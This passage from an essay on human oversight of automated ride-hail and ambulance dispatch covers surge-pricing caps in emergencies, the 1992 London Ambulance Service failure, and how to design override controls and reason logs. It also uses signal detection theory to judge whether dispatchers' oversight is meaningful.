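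In Sydney in December 2014, the delay came from Uber's decision to leave surge pricing on at first, although it knew that a gunman was holding hostages in a café. During the siege, Uber's local account defended the higher fares as a way to bring more drivers into the area. The company later made rides out of the city centre free, and Curran (2014), in *An Apology*, admitted on Uber's behalf that not stopping surge pricing immediately "was the wrong decision".

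The New Republic's *Uber's Prices Surged in Sydney During the Hostage Crisis* pointed out a serious drawback of halting surge pricing in an emergency. Fewer drivers will come to a frightening place at ordinary fares, so everyone may wait longer to leave. Uber eventually addressed this in Sydney by making rides free for passengers while keeping drivers' pay high. A firm that plans a halt should likewise decide separately what passengers will pay and what drivers will earn. The firm pays the difference, which may be one reason to set both amounts before an emergency.

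### Caps that somebody still has to trigger

A cap agreed in advance saves the time spent deciding how far prices may rise. Uber accepted one in New York in July 2014, after critics had accused it of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy (Fortune, 2014). During an "abnormal disruption of the market", such as severe weather or a state of emergency, Uber would charge no more than the fourth-highest price from the previous 60 days, according to Fox Business. In the blizzard of January 2015, the cap in New York City was 2.8 times the normal fare, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*.

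The formula sets the level of the cap, but somebody still has to recognise an emergency. Unlike a snowstorm, an attack does not appear in forecasts days ahead. In Seattle, more than five years after the New York agreement, Uber still relied on its Global Security Center to assess an incident before capping prices.

The Australian state of New South Wales tried to shorten that step after its trains stopped on 8 March 2023 and passengers faced high fares. Uber joined the state's official process for handling transport incidents under an agreement described in the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*. Uber says its security team now has a named contact in the state's transport control centre and receives updates in real time. The agreement limits surge pricing to twice the normal fare until other transport is in place and demand has fallen,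 according to The Daily Aus' *Uber will limit surge pricing in NSW*.

A permanent price ceiling works from the first second of an attack because nobody has to trigger it, but it also applies on busy nights when a higher fare might be justified. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2015 that Lyft's prices never went above three times its regular rate. KING 5's figure of five times the normal fare covers both firms, so Lyft may have abandoned that ceiling by 2020.

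Laws that depend on an official emergency declaration give firms a clear trigger, but the declaration may come too late. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 771* (2026) changed the state's rules on dynamic pricing in governor-declared emergencies, and a New York bill, Smith & Moses' *A7062*, would ban surge pricing in declared emergencies. Most people leaving a shooting will have tried to get a car before a governor declares an emergency, so someone at the firm still has to watch for emergencies.

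### Eighteen hundred assignments an hour

A dispatcher can stop a price surge across a whole district with one decision, but there are too many individual jobs to check them all. Suppose a city's software makes 1,800 assignments an hour, four dispatchers are on shift, and each check takes 20 seconds. Each dispatcher can make 180 checks an hour, so together they can check 720 assignments, or 40%. They would then have no time to answer the phone, help a driver who has broken down or act on anything they find. If those tasks take half their time, they can check 20%.

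Something therefore has to select the cases dispatchers see. NASA proposed this for airline dispatchers, arguing that monitoring everything would take many staff and that people are bad at watching for rare events. Software would pick out situations with slightly raised risk and pass them on. The operator would set thresholds, such as for risk, delay and fuel, that determine how much the software may do alone.

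Whoever sets those thresholds decides which cases dispatchers review. A rule that flags every pickup over ten minutes sends them mostly to passengers with long waits. It can miss a driver on his third long, unpaid pickup of the evening, because each may take nine minutes. Dispatchers may work hard all night without seeing such a case. If the vendor chose the rule and the firm never changed it, the vendor has decided that dispatchers will review passengers' long waits but not drivers' unpaid time.

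The rule also has to flag no more cases than the staff can check. Doubtful cases take longer to check than ordinary ones. If each takes a minute, four dispatchers who do nothing else can clear 240 an hour. A rule that flags 15% of assignments produces 270, so the queue grows by 30 an hour. After two hours, 60 cases are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes, by which time B will long since have reached the bridge. Adding a few more kinds of alert to a board that is already full can therefore stop dispatchers from reaching any alert in time.

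Showing the most urgent cases first helps, and so does removing alerts that are too old to act on. Dispatchers also need some time to check cases that no rule flagged. Suppose 6 bad assignments an hour are among 1,640 that the software did not flag. If the dispatchers check 36 at random each hour, they will find about one of the bad ones in an eight-hour shift. These checks directly protect very few people, but they may reveal a kind of mistake that the rules miss.

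### The London Ambulance Service in October 1992

A queue of this kind helped to overwhelm the London Ambulance Service, one of the world's largest, in 1992. The service received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. Its new dispatch software tracked each ambulance through a radio location system and buttons that crews pressed to report their status, then proposed which ambulance to send. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance. The system required human judgement only when no ambulance was that close.

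For months, staff had used the software with a lot of manual help. Each of London's three divisions had an allocator, who chose the ambulances and worked beside a radio operator and a dispatcher. They kept paper copies of calls, corrected the status of vehicles by hand and overrode the software's proposals when necessary. At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, managers removed the paper, moved the allocators away from the radio operators and began running London as a single area. They told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed and asked for as little voice contact with crews as possible.

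The system coped while there were few calls. As the morning got busier, several problems began to feed one another:

1. **The software lost track of ambulances.** Radio signals failed in some places. Crews pressed the wrong button or none, sometimes because they were busy with a patient, and some took a different vehicle from the one assigned.
2. **It made worse choices.** It sent two ambulances to one patient, or passed over the closest one. This left fewer ambulances for the next call, and the software took longer to search for more distant ones.
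3. **It produced more warnings than staff could clear.** Each mismatch created an exception message, and messages that nobody dealt with created further messages. Calls that already had an ambulance returned to the waiting list. The messages were in no order of priority, and older ones scrolled off the top of the screen.
4. **Staff could not put the records right.** With the paper gone and the radio operators elsewhere, allocators were less able to spot errors. When an allocator clicked on an ambulance, nobody else could assign it, even if the allocator had not yet managed to send it.
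5. **Patients and crews reacted to the delays.** People rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and at the worst point callers waited about ten minutes on average for an answer. Frustrated crews may have reported their status less reliably, which gave the software still worse data.

At one point, staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system, although such a message may be the only record that someone is waiting. The inquiry thought clearing the queue probably increased the number of patients with no ambulance on the way.

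Two days after the system went live, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances", according to Hansard (1992). But the inquiry found that the service had carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its daily average for October. After allowing for repeat calls, it had received only 6% more calls than average. The software was working in the same way as before, but people were working with it differently, which is strong evidence that their corrections had been hiding its faults. This does not show which change did the most damage, because managers made all the changes at once and there were also too few call takers.

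The service returned to its earlier way of working on the afternoon of 27 October, with more call takers on each shift, and managed reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the software froze. A programming error had used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out. The backup server did not take over, because its designers had built it for the paperless system and nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff listened to recordings of calls to make sure they had missed none, and went back to sending ambulances by voice and on paper. The change caused little disruption because few people call at that hour. A fallback that works at 2 a.m. could still fail in the evening rush, so a firm should practise using its fallback when the service is busy.

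The inquiry still recommended automated dispatch for London, but introduced in stages. Human allocators would first get reliable information, and later the software's proposals, as suggestions only. Call takers could send ambulances themselves once everyone had complete confidence in the proposals, and then only within set limits, such as when the ambulance was within ten minutes of the patient.

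### Holds, pins, corrections, halts and reversals

London's allocators had a control that kept an ambulance off other calls but did not ensure that it went anywhere. A good control makes clear what it covers, when it ends and what happens in the meantime. The table gives possible settings for the closed bridge, with invented times and numbers.

| Control | Scope | When it ends | What the dispatcher sees first | Fallback | If nobody responds |
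|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Job 1 | After 60 seconds | Job 1's customer may wait a minute longer | Other jobs go ahead | The software sends the best driver it can find |
| Pin | A's assignment to job 1 | At pickup, or if A falls 5 minutes behind | The total rises by 4 minutes if the bridge is open | Job 1 goes back to the software | The pin ends and an alert appears |
| Travel-time correction | Every trip over the bridge | After 30 minutes, unless renewed | 12 planned trips will change | The map's usual time | It stays while a closure remains likely |
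| Halt | Automatic assignment near the river | After an hour | Staff must assign 180 jobs by hand | The nearest free driver gets each job | The software applies the nearest-driver rule |
| Reversal | Trips planned with the wrong time | When each driver reaches his customer | 25 drivers have not left and 15 have | Drivers too far along keep their trips | Nothing changes |

A dispatcher can hold a job, which stops the system from sending it to a driver while she checks something. A hold can waste more time than it saves. Suppose she needs a minute to find out whether the bridge is closed and thinks a closure is 30% likely. If driver B waits, he loses a minute. If he sets off immediately, there is a 30% chance that he has to come back and loses two minutes, so he loses 0.6 minutes on average. She should let him go and call him back if the bridge is closed. A hold is better when a wrong start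 has much worse consequences, as when B is about to join a motorway that he can't leave for ten minutes, or to drive towards floodwater.

A pin fixes an assignment so that later runs of the software plan around it. This stops the software from undoing the dispatcher's change a few seconds later, but it can also prevent an improvement. Suppose she pins job 1 to A, who is 4 minutes away, and another driver then becomes free one minute from the customer. The software can't give him the job. If she had only barred B from job 1, it could have given the job to the new driver and sent A back to job 2. Barring B also matches her knowledge more closely, because she knows that B can't cross the bridge but doesn't know whether A will remain the best choice. A pin suits cases where she has a reason to want a particular driver, such as when a customer who uses a wheelchair needs A's van.

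To correct travel times for an area, the dispatcher marks the bridge or draws a boundary on the map. The system lists the trips that would change, she enters the closure or the extra minutes, and the software replans. Deciding when to end the correction is harder. In the three-driver example, the break-even point is the same as for making the override, so the system should keep the correction as long as the bridge is more than 40% likely to be closed. That could be all night for a flood or half an hour for a minor crash.

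To halt a zone, the system must stop making new assignments there, show staff which jobs are waiting, and let current trips continue or recall them. The dispatcher should see how much work this creates before she confirms the halt. If assigning a job by hand takes 30 seconds, a zone with 180 jobs an hour needs one and a half dispatchers. A citywide halt would need 15, and the four on shift could handle at most 480 jobs an hour, or 27% of the total. For an area too large for the dispatchers on shift, the firm has to fall back on a simpler automatic rule or stop taking orders.

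A halt also needs a clear end. When Uber and Lyft disabled surge pricing near a subway shooting in Brooklyn in 2022, neither announced how long the halt would last, according to Jalopnik's *Uber, Lyft Face Criticism Over Surge Prices After NYC Subway Shooting*. An open-ended halt is reasonable while a gunman is at large, but someone should be assigned to review it at a fixed time.

Reversing a batch is harder than cancelling it, because some of its drivers will already be on the road. The system can reassign those who have not left, and should recalculate for the others from their current locations. Payments are easier to reverse, although a refund does not help someone who saw the high fare and walked home. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* reports that, after the Sydney trains stopped in March 2023, Uber promised automatic refunds within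 48 hours to anyone who had paid more than its surge cap.

NASA's design for airline dispatchers shows why the last column of the table matters. If the operator does nothing, the software carries out a solution in "veto" mode but waits for her to choose one in "select" mode. When a dispatcher doesn't respond to an ambulance call, the software should normally send an ambulance, since a patient is usually worse off with no ambulance than with the second-best choice. When a dispatcher doesn't respond and a driver is about to enter a street reported as flooded, the software should keep him out.

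### When to ask for confirmation

A confirmation step can prevent slips, such as choosing the wrong driver or halting the wrong zone, but it takes time. In the bridge example, an override that takes effect after one minute saves 2 minutes of pickup time. A confirmation screen that takes 15 seconds to read reduces that saving to 1 minute, because both drivers keep going the wrong way while the dispatcher reads it. Suppose one override in 50 is a slip that adds 10 minutes, and the screen prevents every one. The screen then saves an average of 0.2 minutes per override but adds 1 minute.

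The same confirmation screen makes sense before a halt. If one halt in 50 covers the wrong zone and adds a minute to each of 180 pickups, confirming saves an average of 3.6 minutes of total pickup time per halt. Confirming takes 15 seconds, during which the software assigns fewer than one job in the zone. The two cases differ mainly in how many people a mistake affects and how much harm the delay does, and a firm can estimate both before it decides where to put the screen.

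The warnings on the screen also matter. A dispatcher learns nothing new from "Are you sure?" and will click through it after seeing it a few dozen times. A message such as "This will leave 30 customers without a driver" may stop a mistake, because she may not have known that. A warning that appears only when she overrides the system can also deter justified changes, much like the report form that Sterz and colleagues worry about.

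For small changes, it is usually better for the system to carry out the dispatcher's override at once and give her a few seconds to undo it. A slip then leads to a few seconds of unnecessary driving, and a justified override is not delayed. The firm can ask for her reasons once B has turned round.

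## What logged reasons record and what they are used for

When the dispatcher records why she took job 1 away from B, the firm can use the entry to explain the change to B, to correct the software, and to judge whether she is doing her job well. An entry that helps with one of these can be nearly useless for another.

B needs a plain sentence about his own case, such as "The river bridge was closed, so we gave the job to a driver who did not have to cross it." That sentence is of little use to the engineers who maintain the software, who need the exact stretch of road, the time and the wrong estimate in a form they can count across hundreds of overrides. A manager judging the dispatcher needs to know what she could have known at that moment, and needs the same information about the decisions she did not override.

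Hospitals have collected such reasons for more than twenty years. Their prescribing software warns a doctor who orders two drugs that interact badly, and a doctor who overrides the warning often has to say why. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list the common motives for collecting these reasons: to have evidence in case of a malpractice claim, to inform the pharmacist, to influence the doctor's behaviour, and to find out which warnings need improving. These motives can conflict, because a doctor who imagines a court reading the entry will choose cautious wording that rarely helps anyone repair a faulty warning.

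### A record of the closed-bridge override

In the record below, the dispatcher acts one minute after the drivers set off. The times of day are invented.

| Field | Entry | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 14:05. A to job 2, B to job 1, C to job 3. Total 16 minutes, including 5 for B | Helps engineers find the wrong estimate |
| Display | B's route over the bridge, "no closures reported since 06:00", and the cost of sending A instead | Shows what the dispatcher could have known |
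| Action | 14:06. Marked the bridge as closed. The software gave job 1 to A and job 2 to B | Tells both drivers what changed |
| Reason | Road closed. Heard from a driver by radio, not confirmed | Explains the change and how sure she was |
| Scope | Every trip over the river bridge | Identifies other trips that the closure affects |
| Expiry | 14:36, later renewed until 15:10 | Keeps an old closure from misrouting trips |
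| Outcome | Pickups after 6, 12 and 6 minutes. Police say the bridge was shut from 13:55 to 15:10 | Lets a reviewer check the reason |

The software can fill in most of this itself. The dispatcher enters only the reason, the scope and the expiry.

The display field is easy to forget, but without it nobody can reconstruct a month later what the board showed, because the board changes every few seconds. If the board showed only a green tick beside job 1, the dispatcher had little chance of noticing the closure, and the firm should change the screen before it blames her.

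The words "not confirmed" also protect the dispatcher if the driver was mistaken and the bridge was open, which would make her override look careless in hindsight. With both drivers already a minute into their trips, the override saved time on average only if a closure was more than 80% likely, but a driver's report from the scene could reasonably have made her that sure.

Because the entry covers the bridge and not just job 1, it can also help drivers the dispatcher never thought about. If another driver refused a trip over the bridge at 14:02, the software will have recorded the refusal as unjustified. The firm can use the entry to find that refusal and remove it before it counts towards a suspension.

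### Why unchanged decisions belong in the log

A log of overrides doesn't record the bad assignments a dispatcher left alone, so it can't show what share of bad assignments she caught. Suppose she overrides 40 of the 2,000 assignments in a shift, and 30 of those overrides turn out to be justified. If she left another 60 bad assignments alone, she caught only 30 out of 90, even though three-quarters of her overrides were justified.

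To find the bad assignments among the 1,960 she did not change, someone has to check a sample of them. A random sample of 100 would contain about three bad ones but could easily contain one or five, so the firm needs samples from many shifts before it draws conclusions. The sample should be random rather than based on complaints, because a driver who gets his third long, unpaid pickup of the evening may never complain.

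The log should also distinguish between assignments the dispatcher examined and approved, those that appeared on her board but that she never opened, and those that never reached her board. Otherwise the firm may count her silence as agreement and train its software on approvals she never gave.

### Empty and untrue reasons

Wright and colleagues collected figures on 3.1 million drug-interaction warnings that ten American healthcare organisations showed in 2016. Prescribers overrode 91% of them and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. Each organisation offered between 3 and 100 codes. In about 85,000 overrides, the prescriber chose a reason that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Many organisations used a single list for every type of warning, and some had software that didn't allow separate lists.

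Making a reason compulsory does not ensure that people give one. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres. Prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode a critical warning, but 53% of the entries were blank, possibly because the system accepted a press of the space bar. Pharmacists rated only 20% of all entries, including the blank ones, as useful, meaning that the prescriber clearly knew about the risk and had acted to reduce it.

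A menu of reasons can produce equally empty records. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors selected no reason in 38% of them. In another 43% the reason was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the warning. Doctors could also type an explanation, but 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

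Yet many of the decisions behind these entries were sound. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the Saudi overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied overrides in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. In 80 of these, prescribers had chosen "other" and written nothing, but the patient's notes contained a possible reason for 70 of the 80. A manager who treats a blank entry as proof of a careless override will often be wrong.

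A well-chosen reason code can also be untrue. Slight and colleagues looked at 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. In 121 of the overrides they considered appropriate, the prescriber had promised to "monitor as recommended". Only 43 of these patients (36%) were monitored that way. The share might be higher among prescribers who override less often. Such promises are common. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" among the usual reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction warnings. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns a blood-pressure warning, 650 of 742 overrides included a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

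A dispatcher who selects "will call the driver" makes the same sort of promise. The tool should then place the call or set a reminder, as Wright and colleagues recommend for doctors' monitoring tests.

Some reason codes are reliable for one kind of decision and useless for another. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined 93 intensive-care overrides in which the prescriber had called the warning inaccurate. Reviewers judged the override appropriate for 40 of 48 allergy warnings and 21 of 30 dose warnings, but for none of the 15 drug interaction warnings. A dispatch firm should test each code separately. It might find that "road closed" nearly always matches police records, while "customer urgent" rarely matches any record.

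None of these percentages will apply directly to dispatch. Doctors have to dismiss software warnings, many of them irrelevant, to get on with their work. A dispatcher who decides on her own to move a driver usually has a particular fact in mind, so she may well give better reasons. But if her tool warns her that a change adds four minutes and she has to explain it, she is in almost the same position as the doctors and will probably learn to type "CCCC" too. Dispatch firms can check many reasons more easily than hospitals can. A firm can find out whether a bridge was closed by looking at where its other drivers went, while someone has to read a patient's chart to find out whether she had her blood test.

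### Codes, free text and reasons added later

Reason codes are quick to enter and easy to count. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 20 prescribers used two versions of a simulated ordering system, one with a box for typed reasons and one with a menu. They gave more clinically appropriate reasons with the menu. The menu version also changed the screen's timing and navigation, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. Three prescribers took the new layout to mean that they could not override the warning.

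A menu contains only the reasons its designers thought of, so unexpected reasons turn up in free text. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) describes furious-sounding comments that doctors at the hospital group Partners HealthCare wrote in response to warnings. One warning advised prescribing a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were not taking one. A doctor replied, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The warning had appeared because the software filed carvedilol, a beta blocker, in a different class of drugs.

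The researchers then examined all 120 rules that had attracted at least ten comments, reading up to 50 comments on each and checking them against patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 others left out important information. Together, these 75 rules made up more than a quarter of all rules that had produced a warning over nearly two years.

Wright and colleagues chose not to collect free text because earlier work had shown that it often contained confidential health information and sometimes passwords. Dispatchers' notes could include a customer's illness or the code to her front door, so the firm has to limit who can read them and delete them when they are no longer useful.

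For most dispatch tools, a short menu of reasons with an optional note seems best. The options should depend on which control the dispatcher is using. Someone changing a route might see "road closed or slow", "vehicle unsuitable", "customer's needs", "driver's safety", "fairness between drivers" and "other". The menu should also include "looks wrong, not sure why". Without that option, a dispatcher with only a suspicion will pick a more respectable reason, such as a road closure, and engineers will investigate something that never happened.

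The dispatcher can also explain an override afterwards, when she has time to give a fuller account. By then she knows how it turned out, and she may remember being surer than she was. The system should keep the original entry and add the later one with its own timestamp. The original 14:06 entry is better evidence of what she knew when she acted, while the later account may be more useful to an engineer. If she entered nothing at the time, a recording of the radio message can serve as the first account.

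### How overrides become corrections

Overrides improve the software only if somebody traces them to a cause. Suppose dispatchers cite the river bridge in 14 overrides in a month, 11 of them between eight and nine in the morning. An engineer finds from the drivers' location records that crossings at that hour take 13 minutes, while the map's estimate is 5. She changes the estimate, replays last month's jobs to see which assignments would differ, and watches whether the overrides stop. If they continue, the dispatchers know about some other problem that the new estimate doesn't fix.

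When one rule or drug combination causes many of the warnings, a single correction can spare people thousands of overrides. At Partners, one rule warned doctors about low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. After the team corrected the rule, warnings fell from 977 a week to 474. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that a single combination of blood-thinning drugs caused half of the very severe warnings at another hospital.

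Repeated overrides may also result from the order in which work is done. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning that appeared when doctors opened a list of medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part. Similarly, dispatchers might keep overriding assignments at 6 p.m. because the drivers' new shifts reach the software ten minutes late.

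Counting comments is a poor way to decide what to investigate. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often their warnings received comments, only 8 of the top 20 had faults, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. When they ranked the rules using a list of irritable words and punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had faults. Because the comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital group decided to send all of them to the responsible team every day, with the irritable ones highlighted.

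People can also report the same fault for years without anyone correcting the data behind it. In the intensive-care study, doctors were right to override 40 allergy warnings, but staff corrected only one of the allergy records during the patients' stay. The next doctors to treat the other patients would presumably see the same false warnings. A dispatcher might likewise move B by hand every morning while nobody corrects the travel time. The override form could include a button that sends the suspected error to whoever maintains the map.

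### Learning from the routes drivers take

Drivers who leave the planned route produce a record even if nobody asks them why. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe how DHL uses such records to identify which moves from one stop to the next are feasible. A locked gate may separate two addresses that look a minute apart on the map. If no driver ever goes directly from one to the other, the software can learn to avoid that move without any data about the gate.

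Amazon released data on its drivers' routes for a research competition, on the idea that software could learn from good routes in one place how to plan routes elsewhere. One proposed solution finds rules in the data and adds them to the ordinary search for a short route. In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen use the same data to train a model that predicts the route a driver would take. A solver then looks for the cheapest route within a given distance of the prediction. The firm sets that distance, which can be small enough that the software mostly imitates drivers or large enough that the prediction barely constrains it.

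Dieter and colleagues acknowledge that drivers depart from plans because of personal preference as well as knowledge, and that the firm can't tell how much each contributes without knowing drivers' reasons. They assume that a pattern many drivers share is more likely to reflect knowledge, since preferences vary from person to person. This is plausible for the locked gate, but the couriers in Shanghai shared a tendency to go to the nearest stop, and software that learned from them would learn this tendency even though it often made their routes longer.

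Recorded reasons could help to separate sensible route changes from wasteful ones, but the available data often lacks them. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) describes planned and actual stop sequences from a logistics company in two countries. It lists the driver, arrival information, time windows and distances, but not why the driver changed the order. The distances are measured in straight lines, so two stops on opposite banks of a river can appear close together, and a driver who sensibly visits them an hour apart can look wasteful.

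### The outcome nobody observes

Even an honest reason does not show whether an override helped. In the bridge example, the three pickups took 24 minutes in total. If the detour would have taken 15 minutes, as the dispatcher believed, the original plan would have taken 26 minutes and her override saved two. If the detour would have taken 12, the original plan would have taken 23 minutes and her override added one. Nobody knows which is right, because B never drove the detour. After any override, the firm has to estimate the result of the plan it rejected.

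Software trained to imitate dispatchers can learn overrides that are no longer needed. Suppose roadworks closed a street through an industrial estate in the spring, and dispatchers kept moving trips away from it out of habit after the works finished in June. A model trained on those overrides learns to avoid the estate. Drivers then stop going there, so the firm collects no travel times that could show the street is clear. Dispatchers also have no trips there left to override, so overrides fall and the software appears to have improved.

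Hospitals face the same risk. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes research by Lee and others, who trained a program on past overrides to find warnings that a hospital could remove. The program predicted overrides with 91% to 96% accuracy, but some of the warnings it would have removed might have been important. The accuracy figure measures how well the program predicts what doctors do, not what they should do. At the organisations that Wright and colleagues studied, a program that always predicted an override would have been right 91% of the time. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, frequent false warnings can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the true ones.

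That study looks for false allergy warnings using records of which drugs patients have tolerated, which are evidence about the patients rather than the doctors' habits. A dispatch firm can similarly train its software on measured travel times and confirmed closures, and use overrides only to decide where to look. If nobody has driven the rejected route recently, the firm can block a small random share of the overrides so that some drivers take that route, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts. If 20 trips through the estate average 9 minutes and the way round takes 12, the dispatchers' habit adds 3 minutes to each trip. The firm should never block an override when the dispatcher gives safety as the reason.

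### Logging as surveillance

A record of everything a dispatcher saw, changed and missed is also a minute-by-minute record of her work. She may fear that her manager will search it for mistakes, and the easiest way to avoid blame is to leave the software's plans alone. Reviewing a sample of the plans she left unchanged makes this less tempting, but it also means the firm watches her more closely.

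Requiring a reason may not deter people from overriding. At the two organisations in Wright and colleagues' hospital study that required a reason for every override, prescribers still overrode 93% and 90% of warnings, about the same as elsewhere. But prescribers could meet the requirement by selecting any item from a menu, and the figures don't show what would happen if people expected punishment for their answers.

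Shorter forms take less of a dispatcher's time. If she makes 40 overrides a shift and each form takes 30 seconds, she spends 20 minutes on them. If each takes two taps and 3 seconds, she spends 2 minutes. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital system that lets clinicians rate an answer from 1 to 10, choose from a list of reasons and add an optional comment. A dispatcher's form could omit the rating.

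In an emergency, the system should automatically record the dispatcher's change and its time, carry it out, and ask for the reason only when the queue has cleared, even if entering one takes just two taps. With a deadline at the end of the shift, she would still remember the reason reasonably well. The entry should show that she made it late, so that nobody mistakes it for a note written at the time.

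Limits on using the log for discipline are harder to design. One doctor commented "you are stupid" on the beta-blocker warning. If the hospital had reprimanded people for such remarks, it would have received fewer of the comments that revealed its faulty warning rules. But a firm can't promise never to use the log for discipline, because a dispatcher might invent road closures to give a friend the best jobs. It could promise that no single override or missed error will lead to discipline, define exceptions such as deliberate falsification, and hear the dispatcher's side before it acts. EU law may already protect her if the firm has formally assigned her to oversee the system.

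Removing names before engineers see the data protects dispatchers less than it seems to, because a timestamp such as 14:06 can identify someone who was the only dispatcher on duty. Managers also need to interpret override totals carefully. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a sign of inattention or unsafe care, since an override may be a response to a duplicate warning or a known exception. Totals also depend on local conditions, so a dispatcher who covers the riverside in a wet winter will override more often than a colleague across town.

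A dispatcher also has more reason to write a useful entry if she hears what happened as a result of her last one. The tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations doubted that their feedback had any effect, and the doctors at Partners typed comments that the system did not send to anyone who could fix the rules. A reply can be brief: "Your report changed 12 trips. We now get closures directly from the police." She should get one even when she was wrong, for instance saying that other drivers crossed in 5 minutes that afternoon. At the hospital with the blood-thinner warnings, pharmacists reviewed overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. The prescribers may have listened partly because the pharmacists seldom interrupted them, and only about a particular patient when they did.

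## How to test whether oversight is meaningful or nominal

The easiest figure to take from a log of overrides is the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that a dispatcher changes. It doesn't show whether the dispatcher changed the right decisions. Suppose two dispatchers, Ruth and Colin, each supervise 1,000 assignments, of which 50 are bad, and each overrides 60, a rate of 6%. Ruth catches 40 of the bad assignments and wrongly changes 20 good ones, while Colin catches 3 and wrongly changes 57.

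Ruth and Colin differ in their hit rates and false-alarm rates. The hit rate is the share of bad assignments that a dispatcher overrides, which is 40/50 (80%) for Ruth and 3/50 (6%) for Colin. The false-alarm rate is the share of good assignments that a dispatcher overrides, which is 20/950 (2.1%) for Ruth and 57/950 (6%) for Colin. Colin is as likely to override a good assignment as a bad one, so he would do just as well by picking 60 jobs at random. His overrides change individual trips, but his oversight is nominal as a safeguard against bad assignments.

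If a justified override saves 6 minutes and a mistaken one wastes 4, as in the bridge example, Ruth saves 160 minutes over the 1,000 assignments and Colin wastes 210.

### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI, treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals. Gaube and colleagues describe an overseer as collecting clues until the evidence justifies stepping in.

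The theory measures a person's ability to tell bad decisions from good ones with a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Ruth's d′ is 0.84 − (−2.03), or about 2.9. Colin's two rates are equal, so his d′ is 0.

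A second quantity, the criterion c, measures how much evidence a person wants before overriding:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Ruth's c is 0.6. A third dispatcher, Joan, catches 25 of the 50 bad assignments and wrongly changes only 2 good ones. Her d′ is also about 2.9, but her c is 1.4. She is as good as Ruth at telling bad assignments from good ones but needs to be surer before she acts. The firm should find out why she holds back, and whether her manager has something to do with it, rather than train her to spot bad assignments. Colin needs better information or more training, and encouraging him to override more would make things worse.

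*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people working with automated aids, treats the criterion as a threshold on a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if something were wrong than if all were well. The best threshold for a dispatcher depends on how common bad assignments are and how much time each kind of mistake wastes. Here it is (950/50) × (4/6), or about 12.7. Evidence of that strength raises the chance that an assignment is bad from 5% to 40%, the same break-even point as in the bridge example. Someone with Ruth's ability who used this threshold would catch about 35 bad assignments, wrongly change about 10 good ones and save 170 minutes. Ruth is slightly too quick to override, and Joan, who saves 142 minutes, is too slow.

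A change to the dispatcher's screen can affect either quantity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of accuracy and reliance miss shifts in how much evidence people demand, so two designs can look equally good while one makes people more willing to accept a bad output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models used as overseers. A model's accuracy may change because it detects errors better or because it has become more inclined to reject outputs, and the remedies differ. Comparing published values of c requires checking the sign convention, because a negative value means a tendency to accept the software's advice in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) but a tendency to reject in *Beyond Accuracy*.

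The formulas assume that evidence about good and bad assignments follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true. A single d′ can also hide a failure to catch the most dangerous errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 bad assignments were needlessly long pickups and 10 sent drivers towards floodwater. Ruth would have the same 80% hit rate if she had caught every long pickup and none of the flood routes. A firm should therefore calculate the hit rate separately for each kind of error. It also needs enough cases of each kind, because 40 catches out of 50 is compatible with a true hit rate of about 67% to 89%, and 8 out of 10 with a rate of about 49% to 94%.

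### Planting errors

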